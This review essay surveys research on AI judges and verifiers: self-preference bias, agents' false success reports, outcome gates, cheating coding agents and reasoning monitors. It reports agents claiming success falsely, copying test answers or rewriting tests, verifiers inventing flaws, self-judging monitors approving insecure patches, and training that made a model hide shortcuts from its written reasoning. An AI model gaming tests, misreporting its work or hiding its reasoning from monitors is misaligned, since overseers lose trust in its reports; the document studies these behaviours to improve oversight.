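A fixed critic may become too weak as the worker improves, but if both keep learning, they may start to agree too easily. Abbasloo and Cheng guard against this by never training the side that argues against the answer, so it can't learn to argue less forcefully. They also tested the trained Qwen model against a frozen copy of the original. The trained model's final answers were right 73.2% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the untrained model, so weaker opposition doesn't explain the gain.

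Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a generator to write mathematical proofs and a verifier to check them, alternating between the two. Experts scored proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its score came to theirs. But the verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws, so Shao and colleagues added a meta-verifier to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. The verifier's reward is multiplied by the meta-verifier's mark, so inventing a flaw can reduce the reward to zero. The average mark rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of scoring accuracy. This is weak evidence that the verifier became more honest, because the same meta-verifier's marks were part of its training reward.

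The proof writer had a similar problem. When it had to assess its own proof, it tended to call it correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore made its reward

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (quality of its self-assessment)

A writer can earn a reward of 0.24 for a worthless proof if it says the proof is worthless, but it earns nothing if it calls the proof perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

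As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new examples. In the last two rounds of training, the models labelled these examples without human help. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and a proof got full marks if no analysis found a flaw that the meta-verifier confirmed. But if every analysis misses the same flaw, the proof enters the training data as correct, and the next verifier learns to accept it. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but give no figures.

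Human grading of the finished system is better evidence. Experts found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. It needed a lot of computation. It started with 64 proofs per problem, checked each one 64 times and revised for up to 16 rounds. On the problems it didn't fully solve, it could usually identify the real flaws in its own proofs.

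## Does a model judge its own work too kindly?

Shao and colleagues' proof writer approved its own flawed work. A model can do this for several reasons, which need different remedies. Suppose the model that fixed the web shop's rounding bug compares its patch with another model's and picks its own.

When a model prefers its own patch to another, that patch may be better. A strong model should often choose its own work, so a high rate of doing so isn't evidence of bias. Self-preference is the tendency to pick one's own patch even when the other is equally good. Self-attribution bias is the tendency to rate the same patch more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own, and it can occur without a second patch. A model may also make the same error when writing and reviewing a patch, such as misreading the bug report. This isn't favouritism, because the model would approve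 any patch based on that error, whoever wrote it.

Different tests detect different causes of leniency. Showing one judge the same patch in two ways reveals self-attribution bias. Comparing the author's rating of a patch with other judges' ratings controls for quality, but the author may still rate the patch highly because of a mistake it made when writing it. Another test replaces the author's wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer to see whether the judge is fooled as easily.

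### The same patch as a new message or an earlier reply

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI write patches for real software bugs and rate how correct the patches were. The bugs' official tests established which patches worked. The ratings were less reliable when the conversation presented a patch as the model's own work:

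| Where the patch appears | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| In a user's message, in a new conversation | 0.99 |
| In the model's previous reply | 0.92 |
| In the same reply as the rating | 0.89 |

A random broken patch therefore got a higher rating than a random working one about 1% of the time in a new conversation and about 11% of the time in the same reply. AUROC fell because the ratings of broken patches rose more than those of working ones. If the bias had raised every rating equally, AUROC wouldn't have changed, and a developer could have corrected for the bias with a stricter threshold. An AUROC of 0.99 is exceptionally high for a model judging code without running it, so the drop is more informative than the starting level.

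The bias also affected judgments of safety. In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the conversation presented it as the monitor's own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had just disclosed the document itself. Large shifts in the opposite direction were 5 to 10 times rarer. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

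Tests on other models' work can miss a model's leniency toward its own. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the conversation presented them as Claude's own. That comparison changes the judge as well as the author, but when Khullar and colleagues paired each judge with each author, ratings generally rose most for the judge's own patches. Seven of the ten models rated essays they hadn't written more harshly, on average, when the conversation presented the essays as theirs. A developer who tests a self-reviewing agent on old patches it didn't write may therefore wrongly conclude that it has no bias.

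The coding test used patches that the models had written, whereas Tsui's tests of the self-correction blind spot inserted errors into the models' replies. But each patch was a single action, so the experiments don't show how large the bias is after hundreds of steps, or after compaction has replaced the original conversation with a summary.

### Ranking one's own answers

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured self-preference in newer models. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. The researchers define the bias as

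(average rank from the other judges) − (rank from the author)

If a model ranks its own answer second and the other judges rank it fourth on average, the bias is 2. The table combines the reported biases with average ranks derived from how often each model placed its own answer above a competitor's.

| Model | Rank from itself | Rank from the others | Bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.74 | 4.68 | 2.94 |
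| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.44 | 3.66 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.84 | 4.08 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.04 | 2.01 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 5.89 | 6.62 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.02 | 4.70 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.81 | 4.46 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.68 | 7.00 | 0.32 |

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. Counting how often each model picked itself would have been misleading. Claude Opus 5 almost always put its own answer first, but the other judges also ranked its answers highly. Qwen3.8-27B usually put its own answer near the bottom, though not quite as low as the others did. This gap in places is also an imperfect measure of bias, because no answer can rank above first. Opus could have scored at most 1.01, so its 0.97 doesn't show that it is a fairer judge than Gemini 3.7 Flash.

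Scores out of five were harder to interpret than ranks. GPT-5.6 Terra was generally a strict marker, so it gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other judges did, even though it ranked them more than two places higher.

These results are strong evidence that a model rates its own answers more favourably than other models do, but weaker evidence that it does so because the answers are its own. If a model has learned the wrong dose of a drug, it will recommend that dose and then approve the recommendation. It may also score a kind of detail more highly than other judges do, whoever wrote the answer. Only an outside standard can show which judge is right, and the doctors' review of the answers was still incomplete.

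In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to test whether models favor their own answers over others of equal quality. They counted two answers as equal if their scores, averaged over GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, differed by no more than 0.25 points out of 10. They then measured how often a model picked its own answer from such a pair, and subtracted a baseline measured on pairs without its answers. Across 20 models, the more capable ones were not less biased, and were sometimes more biased. But the two scoring models' marks for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, so many of the "equal" pairs may not have been equal. Human experts agreed with the classification in about 80% of cases chosen for being difficult.

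### How much is really favouritism?

Earlier studies often measured how likely a model was to prefer its own wrong answer to a right one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a model that can't solve a question may also be bad at judging answers to it. They repeated the measurements with a control, replacing the model's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question.

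Llama 3.3 70B preferred its own wrong answer 65.4% of the time on a set of general-knowledge questions. It preferred another model's wrong answer about 42% of the time, so only 23.3 percentage points could be due to the answer being its own. Llama 3.1 8B preferred its own wrong answer 35.5% of the time, but by the same comparison only 0.3 points could be due to the answer being its own.

On average, the control removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference, but about half of the results remained statistically significant. The average combines models that showed no bias, or the opposite bias, with models that kept much of theirs. The results were similar when Roytburg and colleagues used only wrong answers that matched the judge's own, so shared mistakes don't fully explain the remaining self-preference. Most of the models were from 2024 or earlier. The newer medical results came from a different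 kind of measurement, so the 89.6% can't be subtracted from them.

Objective criteria might be expected to leave less room for bias. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this using rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria. In the programming part, the judges had to say whether a program would pass each of a set of hidden tests, without running it. The researchers compared two false acceptance rates:

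(share of its own failures that a judge passes) / (share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

This ratio was 20 for GPT-5. That overstates the problem, because GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly and rarely passed other models' failures. A judge that wrongly passes 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own would have the same ratio.

GPT-5's failures might also have been harder to spot, since it was one of the best models in the group at programming. When Pombal and colleagues compared only programs that judges in general found about equally hard to assess, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 wherever it could be measured. But gpt-oss-120B's ratio fell from 6.0 to 1.1 among the hardest programs. Shared errors could still plausibly explain much of the gap.

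The same experiment found much less bias on IFEval, a benchmark of simple instructions such as "no commas". Eleven of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1, but only two of those ratios, 1.08 and 1.30, differed significantly from 1. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4.6 points out of 100 and the smallest Gemma model by about 11, while the Llama models showed no clear preference for themselves.

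### Which findings conflict?

*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) also used IFEval, but tested whether models resist good corrections to their own text. Four models wrote responses, and a program identified 85 drafts that broke an instruction and an edit that fixed each one. The model that wrote the draft decided, in the original conversation, whether to accept the edit, and a model from another family made the same decision in a new conversation. Models rejected 15.3% of the good edits to their own drafts and 20.4% of those to another model's drafts, a difference of −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7).

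This result hardly conflicts with the IFEval results from Pombal and colleagues, where the bias was small for most judges. If a judge misses 20% of other models' violations, a ratio of 1.30 means it misses 26% of its own, and a test with 85 drafts could easily fail to detect a difference of that size. The outside models also varied widely in strictness, rejecting between 9% and 44% of the edits depending on which model had written the draft. Strict outside models could have hidden some bias in the models that wrote the drafts. Guey and Bougault don't rule out effects smaller than about 13 points.

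The IFEval test doesn't contradict Khullar and colleagues either, although models judged their own earlier replies in both experiments. A proposed edit shows the model where the fault is, whereas a model rating its own patch has to find the fault first. The IFEval test also compared the model that wrote the reply with a different model, not with the same model in a new conversation. The test gives some reassurance about loops with outside feedback, since models accepted about 85% of the valid fixes to their own replies. But the models were small or mid-sized and the faults were simple, so the same may not hold for a disputed design decision in a large program.

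Studies disagree more about labels. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, choose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. All ten then rated the sets on a seven-point scale. Because the elements were already written, the sets didn't reflect any model's writing style.

Some sets were labelled as "your own selection" and others as coming from "another language model", whether or not this was true. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label. The actual source made no significant difference. Six of the ten judges both raised their scores for sets labelled as their own and lowered them for sets labelled as another model's.

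Khullar and colleagues, by contrast, call the effect of explicit labels weak. In their tests, when a judge was told who had written a patch, its average rating typically moved by less than 0.5 points out of 10. The 0.43 points for story elements would be about 0.7 on that scale, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as small. When Chae and colleagues repeated their test on research proposals, the label moved the overall score by 0.20 points on a scale of 1 to 10 and lowered feasibility scores. Labels seem to have a modest effect that varies with the task, while placing the work in the model's own reply can have a much larger effect.

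The results without labels are harder to reconcile. GPT-5.5 gave its own story sets an average of 5.78 and other models' sets 4.92, but its sets may have been better. After adjusting for the quality of each model's sets and the strictness of each judge, Chae and colleagues found almost no self-preference, an average of 0.003 points. That figure excludes two judges that gave most sets nearly the same score. Including them raised the average to 0.18, although an analysis that allowed the bias to differ between judges found no significant effect. The medical test also controlled for quality and strictness, yet all eight judges favoured their own answers.

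Several differences could account for this. The medical judges ranked full answers side by side, including their claims and style, while the story judges rated one list at a time. Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference when judges compared two answers than when they checked answers against a rubric or gave a score. Nobody has tested the same models on both tasks with the same form of judging, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

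### Predicting one's own behaviour

A model can know something about its own behaviour and still miss its own mistakes. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, introduced Introspect-Bench, a set of 796 problems that test how well models predict themselves. Without reasoning first, a model has to:

- predict a particular word, such as the fifth, in a reply it hasn't yet written
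- predict which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning
- work out which of five similar questions led to one of its answers
- write clues that will help a new copy of itself guess a secret word

On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (p = 0.021). GPT-5.2's predictions of what it would choose in the dilemmas after reasoning were also closer to those choices than its immediate answers were. These results suggest that models have some information about themselves that other models lack.

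However, none of the tasks requires the model to judge whether an answer is correct. In the web shop, a model might correctly predict that it will edit the rounding function but not notice that the edit breaks the invoices.

Models that were good at one kind of self-prediction weren't always good at the others. Llama 3.3 70B was best at predicting words (60%) and choices (70%), but identified the right question only 42% of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast was best at identifying questions (61%), but below average at predicting its choices. If skill at one kind of self-prediction doesn't reliably carry over to another, it is poor evidence that a model can find its own errors.

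### What reduces the bias?

Asking for the rating in a new conversation is a simple remedy for self-attribution bias, and in the coding test it made the ratings almost perfect. It takes more computation than a follow-up question, because the software can't reuse its processing of the earlier conversation. It also doesn't remove the model's blind spots.

Hiding the author's name did not reduce the medical judges' preference for their own answers. On the same 200 questions, they favoured their own answers by 1.24 places when the names were hidden and by 1.15 when they were shown. Labels such as "your own selection" can shift scores, so leaving them out is still sensible, but a judge can respond to the content and style of an answer without knowing who wrote it.

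A rubric doesn't remove the bias either. Ansari and colleagues measured a bias of 1.22 places with a rubric and 1.26 without one. Yang and colleagues report that the bias fell by 31.5% on average when judges compared answers on separate qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, instead of giving one overall verdict. A computer could have run the tests that produced GPT-5's ratio of 20, and where a program can check a criterion, it makes more sense to run the program than to have a model guess the result.

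Another option is to use a different model as the judge. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared judges drawn from 37 open-weight models on nine sets of problems in maths, logic and general knowledge. They measured each judge's benefit as

(share of accepted answers that are right) − (share of all answers that are right)

In the first gate example above, the benefit was 22 points.

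For the strongest families tested, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, the benefit was close to zero when a model judged its own answers, small when it judged others in its family, and largest when it judged models from other families. The judges saw only the problem and the answer, so self-attribution bias can't explain the poor result for self-checking. One likely reason is that these models had already checked their work. Phrases like "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

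The comparison probably overstates the advantage of using a judge from a different model family. It averages each judge's results over many workers, and a strong judge gains more from checking weaker models because they leave more errors to remove. A developer with one particular worker needs to know which judge is best for that worker, which these averages don't show. Better evidence is Lu and colleagues' finding that the more a worker's solutions resembled the judge's own, the more wrong answers the judge accepted, both within and between families.

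The medical results also suggest that another model from the author's family is a poor substitute for an independent judge. On average, two judges from the author's family, one of them the author itself, ranked an answer 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. If both judges count equally in that average, this figure and the author's own bias of 1.22 places imply that authors ranked their answers about 1.4 places higher than other families did, and that the other model in the family ranked them about 1.2 places higher. Using GPT-5.6 Terra instead of GPT-5.6 Sol to judge Sol's answers might therefore remove little of the bias.

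A panel of judges can reduce the effect of one judge's bias. On IFEval, a majority vote of five models from different families was at least as accurate as its members and showed less self-preference, though some remained. Pombal and colleagues found that including accurate judges mattered more than including judges from different families.

Using judges from different model families doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. Hossain and colleagues found a similar overlap in errors across 73 other panels with varied prompts, model families and providers, and they propose giving less weight to agreement between judges that tend to err together. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even language models and decision models, a cheaper kind of judge, make some of the same errors. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors,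 even when they reasoned at length. The human raters may have disagreed among themselves on some of these cases, so the judges may have been wrong less often than the scores imply.

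## Can a separate judge tell whether an agent has finished?

A judge from another model family can't be biased towards its own work, but it still has to find out whether the job is done. In the web shop, the worker may say in its last message that the invoices now round correctly when they don't. A judge that reads only that message and the log may wrongly accept the job as finished.

### How often agents wrongly report success

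In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) counted false successes on two benchmarks that check the final state of a database instead of relying on the agent's account. One is τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Advani took 9,876 runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, from its public leaderboard. The agent failed in 1,730 of them.

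A program sorted the failures by searching each agent's last message for set phrases. It counted "successfully" or "has been" as a claim of success, and "I cannot" or a transfer to a human as an admission of failure. It labeled a message unclear if it contained both a claim and an admission, or neither. A person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
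| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecoms | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

In the telecoms tasks, the simulated customer can also act, for example by changing a phone setting, and check the result. This may discourage false claims, but telecoms is only one domain, with 15 false successes, and it differs from the other two in other ways. False successes also varied widely by model, making up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

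These percentages are shares of failures, but a customer would want to know how often a claim of success is false. The runs contained 8,146 real successes and 616 failures that agents reported as successes. If agents reported every real success, about 7% of their claims of success were false.

The rate was much higher on AppWorld, the benchmark of everyday apps. Some agents there end a task by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so the labels don't depend on the agent's wording. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with such a status, the agent had written "success". The paper's counts imply that about 71% of these agents' success reports were false. But the figures cover only two of the four agent designs, because the other two never wrote "fail". The models were also old (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder), so these rates are weak evidence about current agents.

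### What the judges missed

Advani then had five models judge about 300 of the τ²-Bench runs. Each judge reported whether the agent had completed the task and how confident it was in that verdict. The table gives the AUROC for telling false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Judge | Whole run | Without the last message | Requests and tool records only | Whole run and task specification |
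| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.55 | – |

No judge reached 0.65 with any prompt, including one that gave it a checklist and one that told it to go through the run turn by turn.

Advani concludes that confident closing messages misled the judges. The main evidence is that the judges rated failed runs as more complete when the agent claimed success than when it admitted failure. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because a judge should be surer that a run failed when the agent admits it. Removing the last message is a better test. It raised the scores of four judges, though Llama's hardly changed. The best score was still only 0.64, so confident wording at the end explains only part of the problem.

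The task specification's small benefit is more surprising, since it listed the actions the agent should have taken. The test format may be partly responsible. The instructions asked for only a verdict and a confidence score, so models that don't reason before answering had little room to compare the run with the list. Four of the five judges also dated from 2024 or early 2025, making them older than the agents they judged.

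The choice of runs also made the task harder. Every false success was in the test because its last message sounded successful, and the score left out the honest failures, which are easier to spot. The same judges would probably do better at separating all failures from all successes.

The AppWorld test of judges is much less informative because all 200 runs had failed. Half of the agents had claimed success and half had admitted failure. A perfect judge would have called every run unfinished and scored 0.5. The best score of 0.54 therefore does not by itself support Advani's suggestion that the judges mistook long sequences of actions for success.

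### Counting words instead

A much simpler monitor did better on τ²-Bench. Advani trained classifiers on how often words and pairs of words appeared in the runs. On tasks absent from the training data, the main classifier scored 0.83, an even simpler one scored 0.85, and a neural network with 184 million parameters did no better than either. The main classifier took about a millisecond per run, and a judge took about four seconds.

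The classifier learns from labelled runs which phrases tend to accompany failure, without checking the database. The labels may have made this too easy, because a run had to contain a phrase such as "successfully" to count as a false success, but not to count as a real one. A classifier could therefore score well partly by looking for those phrases.

Advani checked for this in two ways. Removing the 30 most useful words and phrases lowered the score only from 0.940 to 0.939, and a classifier trained without the last message still scored 0.924. But the first check, and apparently the second, used test data that shared tasks with the training data. The classifier could have scored well by recognising tasks on which agents usually fail, so the checks don't rule out the problem.

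Advani also reports that if people can review 10% of the runs, the classifier's ranking will find 72% of the false successes and the best judge's only 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge because the two ranked different sets of runs. The published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's set but about 45% of the judge's, where even a perfect ranking could put at most about 22% of them in the top tenth. AUROC doesn't depend on this proportion, so the classifier's lead on that measure stands. On the judge's test set, the classifier's AUROC was 0.834, and combining it with the judge raised this to 0.855.

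Such a classifier doesn't transfer well to a new setting. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, the best version averaged only about 0.70. Phrases about flight changes are of little use for judging returns. Adding 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new domain raised the score to 0.83. A classifier trained on runs by 2024 models scored 0.73 on runs by newer models, so a change of model can also require retraining.

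The AppWorld classifier, which used the sequence of actions instead of words, scored 0.95. Its data, like the data in the judges' test, contained only failed runs. It predicted whether a failed agent would admit failure, not whether an agent had finished.

Even on familiar tasks, half of the runs that the τ²-Bench classifier flagged at the 10% level were false alarms. The classifier is accurate enough to choose runs for a person to review, but not to undo an agent's work automatically.

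### Three gates for a signup page

In customer service, the tool records in the transcript show much of what the agent did. For some goals, though, the transcript can't show whether the agent succeeded. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent edit a website to get more visitors to sign up. They had previously seen an agent loop on a real website approve all 57 work cycles it assessed over six weeks, while signups, payments and traffic stayed at zero or flat.

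In the experiment, the agent could change the page, its text and the steps for signing up. A program then simulated a fixed group of visitors. Their chance of signing up depended on whether the page had a clear button, how large it was, how many steps there were and how long the text was. The agent ran on a separate network with no route to this program, so it couldn't read or alter the count of sign-ups.

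After each edit, a gate either accepted the new version or restored the last accepted one. Park and Choi compared three gates:

- The first accepted an edit if the agent reported that it was an improvement.
- The second used a stronger model as a judge. It read the files, the agent's summary, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts, but not the number of signups. Its prompt told it to demand evidence and warned that decorative edits could put visitors off.
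- The third accepted an edit only if simulated signups rose.

Each gate had three runs of six edits, for 54 edits in all. The agent claimed every edit was an improvement, but 56% did not increase signups. The starting page had about 33 signups, and the table gives averages over the three runs.

| Gate | Edits accepted per run | Accepted edits with no gain | Signups, best version | Signups, final version |
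| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's own report | 6.0 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Judge | 3.0 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulated signups | 2.7 | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

In one run with the first gate, the agent undid part of its own progress. It removed two steps, rewrote the page around a clear button and then removed a third step. These changes raised signups from 33 to 104. It then added a line about the site's popularity, then an email field, then a customer's testimonial. Each addition lowered signups, and the run ended at 91.

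The signup gate accepts only increases, so its final version is always its best and the zero isn't a finding. The experiment can measure how well the judge did without the count.

The judge accepted 63% of the edits that raised signups and 40% of those that didn't. Since 44% of all edits raised signups, the gate formula gives

0.44 × 0.63 / (0.44 × 0.63 + 0.56 × 0.40) ≈ 0.55

The judge increased the share of accepted edits that worked from 44% to about 55%, but it also rejected three of every eight improvements.

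These percentages imply that the judge accepted only nine edits, four of which reduced signups. With so few, the true share of bad edits among those it accepts could be anywhere from about 19% to 73%. Accepting five of eight good edits and four of ten bad ones could also be luck, so the experiment doesn't establish that this judge was any better than chance.

In one of its mistakes, the judge accepted a new banner with a list of benefits, which looked like a sensible way to attract visitors. Signups fell by 23 because the page had become too large. The judge could work out the page's size, but it didn't know how much size mattered to these visitors.

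The experiment's main weakness is that Park and Choi chose how much each feature mattered. If testimonials had attracted the simulated visitors, the judge would have been right to accept them. They reply that most ideas that experts find plausible also fail to help in real website experiments. They acknowledge that the size of the judge's error depends on their settings, and claim only that a gap exists.

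Another reason for caution is that the paper is a preliminary draft about one agent model. Park and Choi also changed their definition of an error after writing down their hypotheses, though the new definition is more sensible. The original plan counted an accepted edit as an error only if it left signups exactly the same. By that definition all three gates would have scored zero, because every bad edit they accepted had lowered signups.

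The signup gate both rejected bad edits and told the agent how many signups each edit had gained. In a further test to separate these two effects, the final page averaged 110 signups when the agent learned only whether its edit had passed, compared with 113 when it also received the numbers. The benefit seems to come mostly from the rejections, though this test again had only three runs.

### When the product contains the answer

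Park and Choi also gave the agent a task in which success was visible on the page. The page needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. With this list, the same judge accepted every edit that met more requirements and rejected the rest. The gate that relied on the agent's report still accepted every edit, though half of them achieved nothing.

In an earlier version of the test, the judge saw only shortened files, without the exact changes or its earlier verdicts, and 17% of the edits it accepted on this task had achieved nothing. Park and Choi attribute the improvement to the added information. This is plausible, but they revised the test after seeing the first result, and the sample was again small.

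Judges have also done well on code. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) tested whether judges could catch coding agents that cheat. They gave the agents 154 hard programming problems and left most of the tests in files that the agents could read and edit, so an agent could cheat by copying the expected answers into its program or by rewriting the tests. The judges then read the problem and the finished program.

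On problems with clear specifications, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. A program that contains a list of test answers is easy to recognise from its code. Khullar and colleagues likewise found that models in a new conversation rated patches almost perfectly without running them.

However, *EvilGenie* reports only 12 cases of cheating among 308 programs, and its rates imply that only about four were on the clear problems. People reviewed only the programs that a judge or another check had flagged, plus a sample of the rest, so a case that every check missed would probably not count as a judge's error. The judges made more mistakes on nine ambiguous problems, where it was often debatable what counted as cheating.

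The τ²-Bench results suggest that a judge needs more than the right evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had tool records showing what the agents had tried to do and a list of the correct actions, yet it scored 0.63. Checking five requirements on a short page is much easier than comparing a long conversation with a list of actions. Advani's experiment can't show how well a late-2026 model would do with the same evidence and room to reason.

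In the web shop, a developer could make the judge's task more like the easy one by having the harness print a test invoice after the repair and give it to the judge with the correct total. The judge then wouldn't have to reconstruct the result from the worker's log.

### When measured outcomes mislead

A measured outcome can also reward the wrong thing. In one of Park and Choi's runs, the agent removed the step in which new users confirm their email address. Simulated signups rose by seven, so the edit counted as an improvement. The judge rejected the edit because it would only add unverified accounts.

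For a real business, the judge may well have been right. If so, it turned down two of seven improvements instead of three of eight. The signup gate counts only accounts, so it would have accepted the edit. Park and Choi acknowledge the problem and suggest using several measures, or one that takes quality into account, such as confirmed signups.

Real outcomes are also noisy, whereas the simulator used the same visitors every time. Suppose a page gets 100 signups a day and an edit would add six on average. Daily counts vary by about ten by chance, so a gate that compares one day before the edit with one day after would accept it only about two-thirds of the time. It would also accept an edit that loses six signups about a third of the time. Those rates are not much better than the judge's 63% and 40%. With 25 days of data for each version, the gate would decide correctly about 98% of the time,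 but each edit would take nearly a month to assess.

A gate that requires an immediate increase also blocks useful work that has no immediate effect, such as tidying the code, and would stop an agent from making a page temporarily worse as part of a larger redesign.

Tests of code have similar gaps. Gabor and colleagues hid up to 30% of each problem's tests from the agents, expecting programs that cheated to pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. In three cases, Claude Code wrote a program that passed all the tests by using a shortcut that didn't solve the general problem. Some programs that didn't cheat failed a hidden test because they were too slow or mishandled an unusual input. The hidden tests added little to what the judges had already found.

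### Reading the agent's reasoning

A monitor can also read the reasoning an agent writes before it acts. That reasoning may reveal a plan to cheat on a test, even if the agent's final report doesn't mention it.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

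A monitor that relied on these mentions would have got the trend wrong. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model mentioned about 89 of the 100 and about 80 of the 126, so the monitor would have reported a fall of about 10%.

Models may also do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team is working on monitors that read a model's internal activity, the numbers the network computes as it runs. Anthropic already uses some of these monitors in production, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

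Such a monitor might catch an agent that reports success when its internal activity suggests the task is unfinished. It would be less useful when the agent is mistaken, like the web-shop agent that never opened the invoice file.

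## What do supervision and review add on projects lasting hours or days?

Researchers and companies have tested checks on tasks that range from a few dozen actions to months of work.

| Task | Typical length | Source of the score | Kind of checker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Household simulation (ALFWorld) | Up to 30 actions per attempt, up to 12 attempts | The simulator | Self-critique between attempts |
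| Mazes (Orchestrator) | Up to two hours | Reaching the exit | Calculated scores, with or without a coordinating model |
| Web and file research (GAIA) | Minutes to tens of minutes | An answer key | Supervisor agent |
| Customer service (τ²-Bench) | One conversation | The final state of a database | Model judges, word-counting classifier |
| Pricing in an online marketplace | One week | Sales and targets | Reflection agent |
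| Running an office shop | Several months | Profit | Manager agent |
| Building whole applications | Several hours | The engineer who built the system | Evaluator with a browser |
| Building a database engine | Four hours or more | A hidden test suite | Several kinds of reviewer |
| Building games | Three cycles of planning, coding and testing | A benchmark | Separate tester |

The results for the shop, the applications and the database come from companies' case reports on their own systems, in which many things changed at once. Only the game-building study removed one part of the review process and measured the difference.

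Agents can now attempt much longer tasks than most of these. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate models' time horizons for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Public models' time horizons on tasks with checkable answers now reach up to 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025, and double about every 3.6 months.

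A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take people about 27 hours. The horizon measures human working time, not how long the agent runs. If errors came at a constant rate, as in the formula from Sinha and colleagues, the same model would be 90% reliable only on tasks of up to about four hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% under every treatment of the human times. But a systematic error in those times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short.

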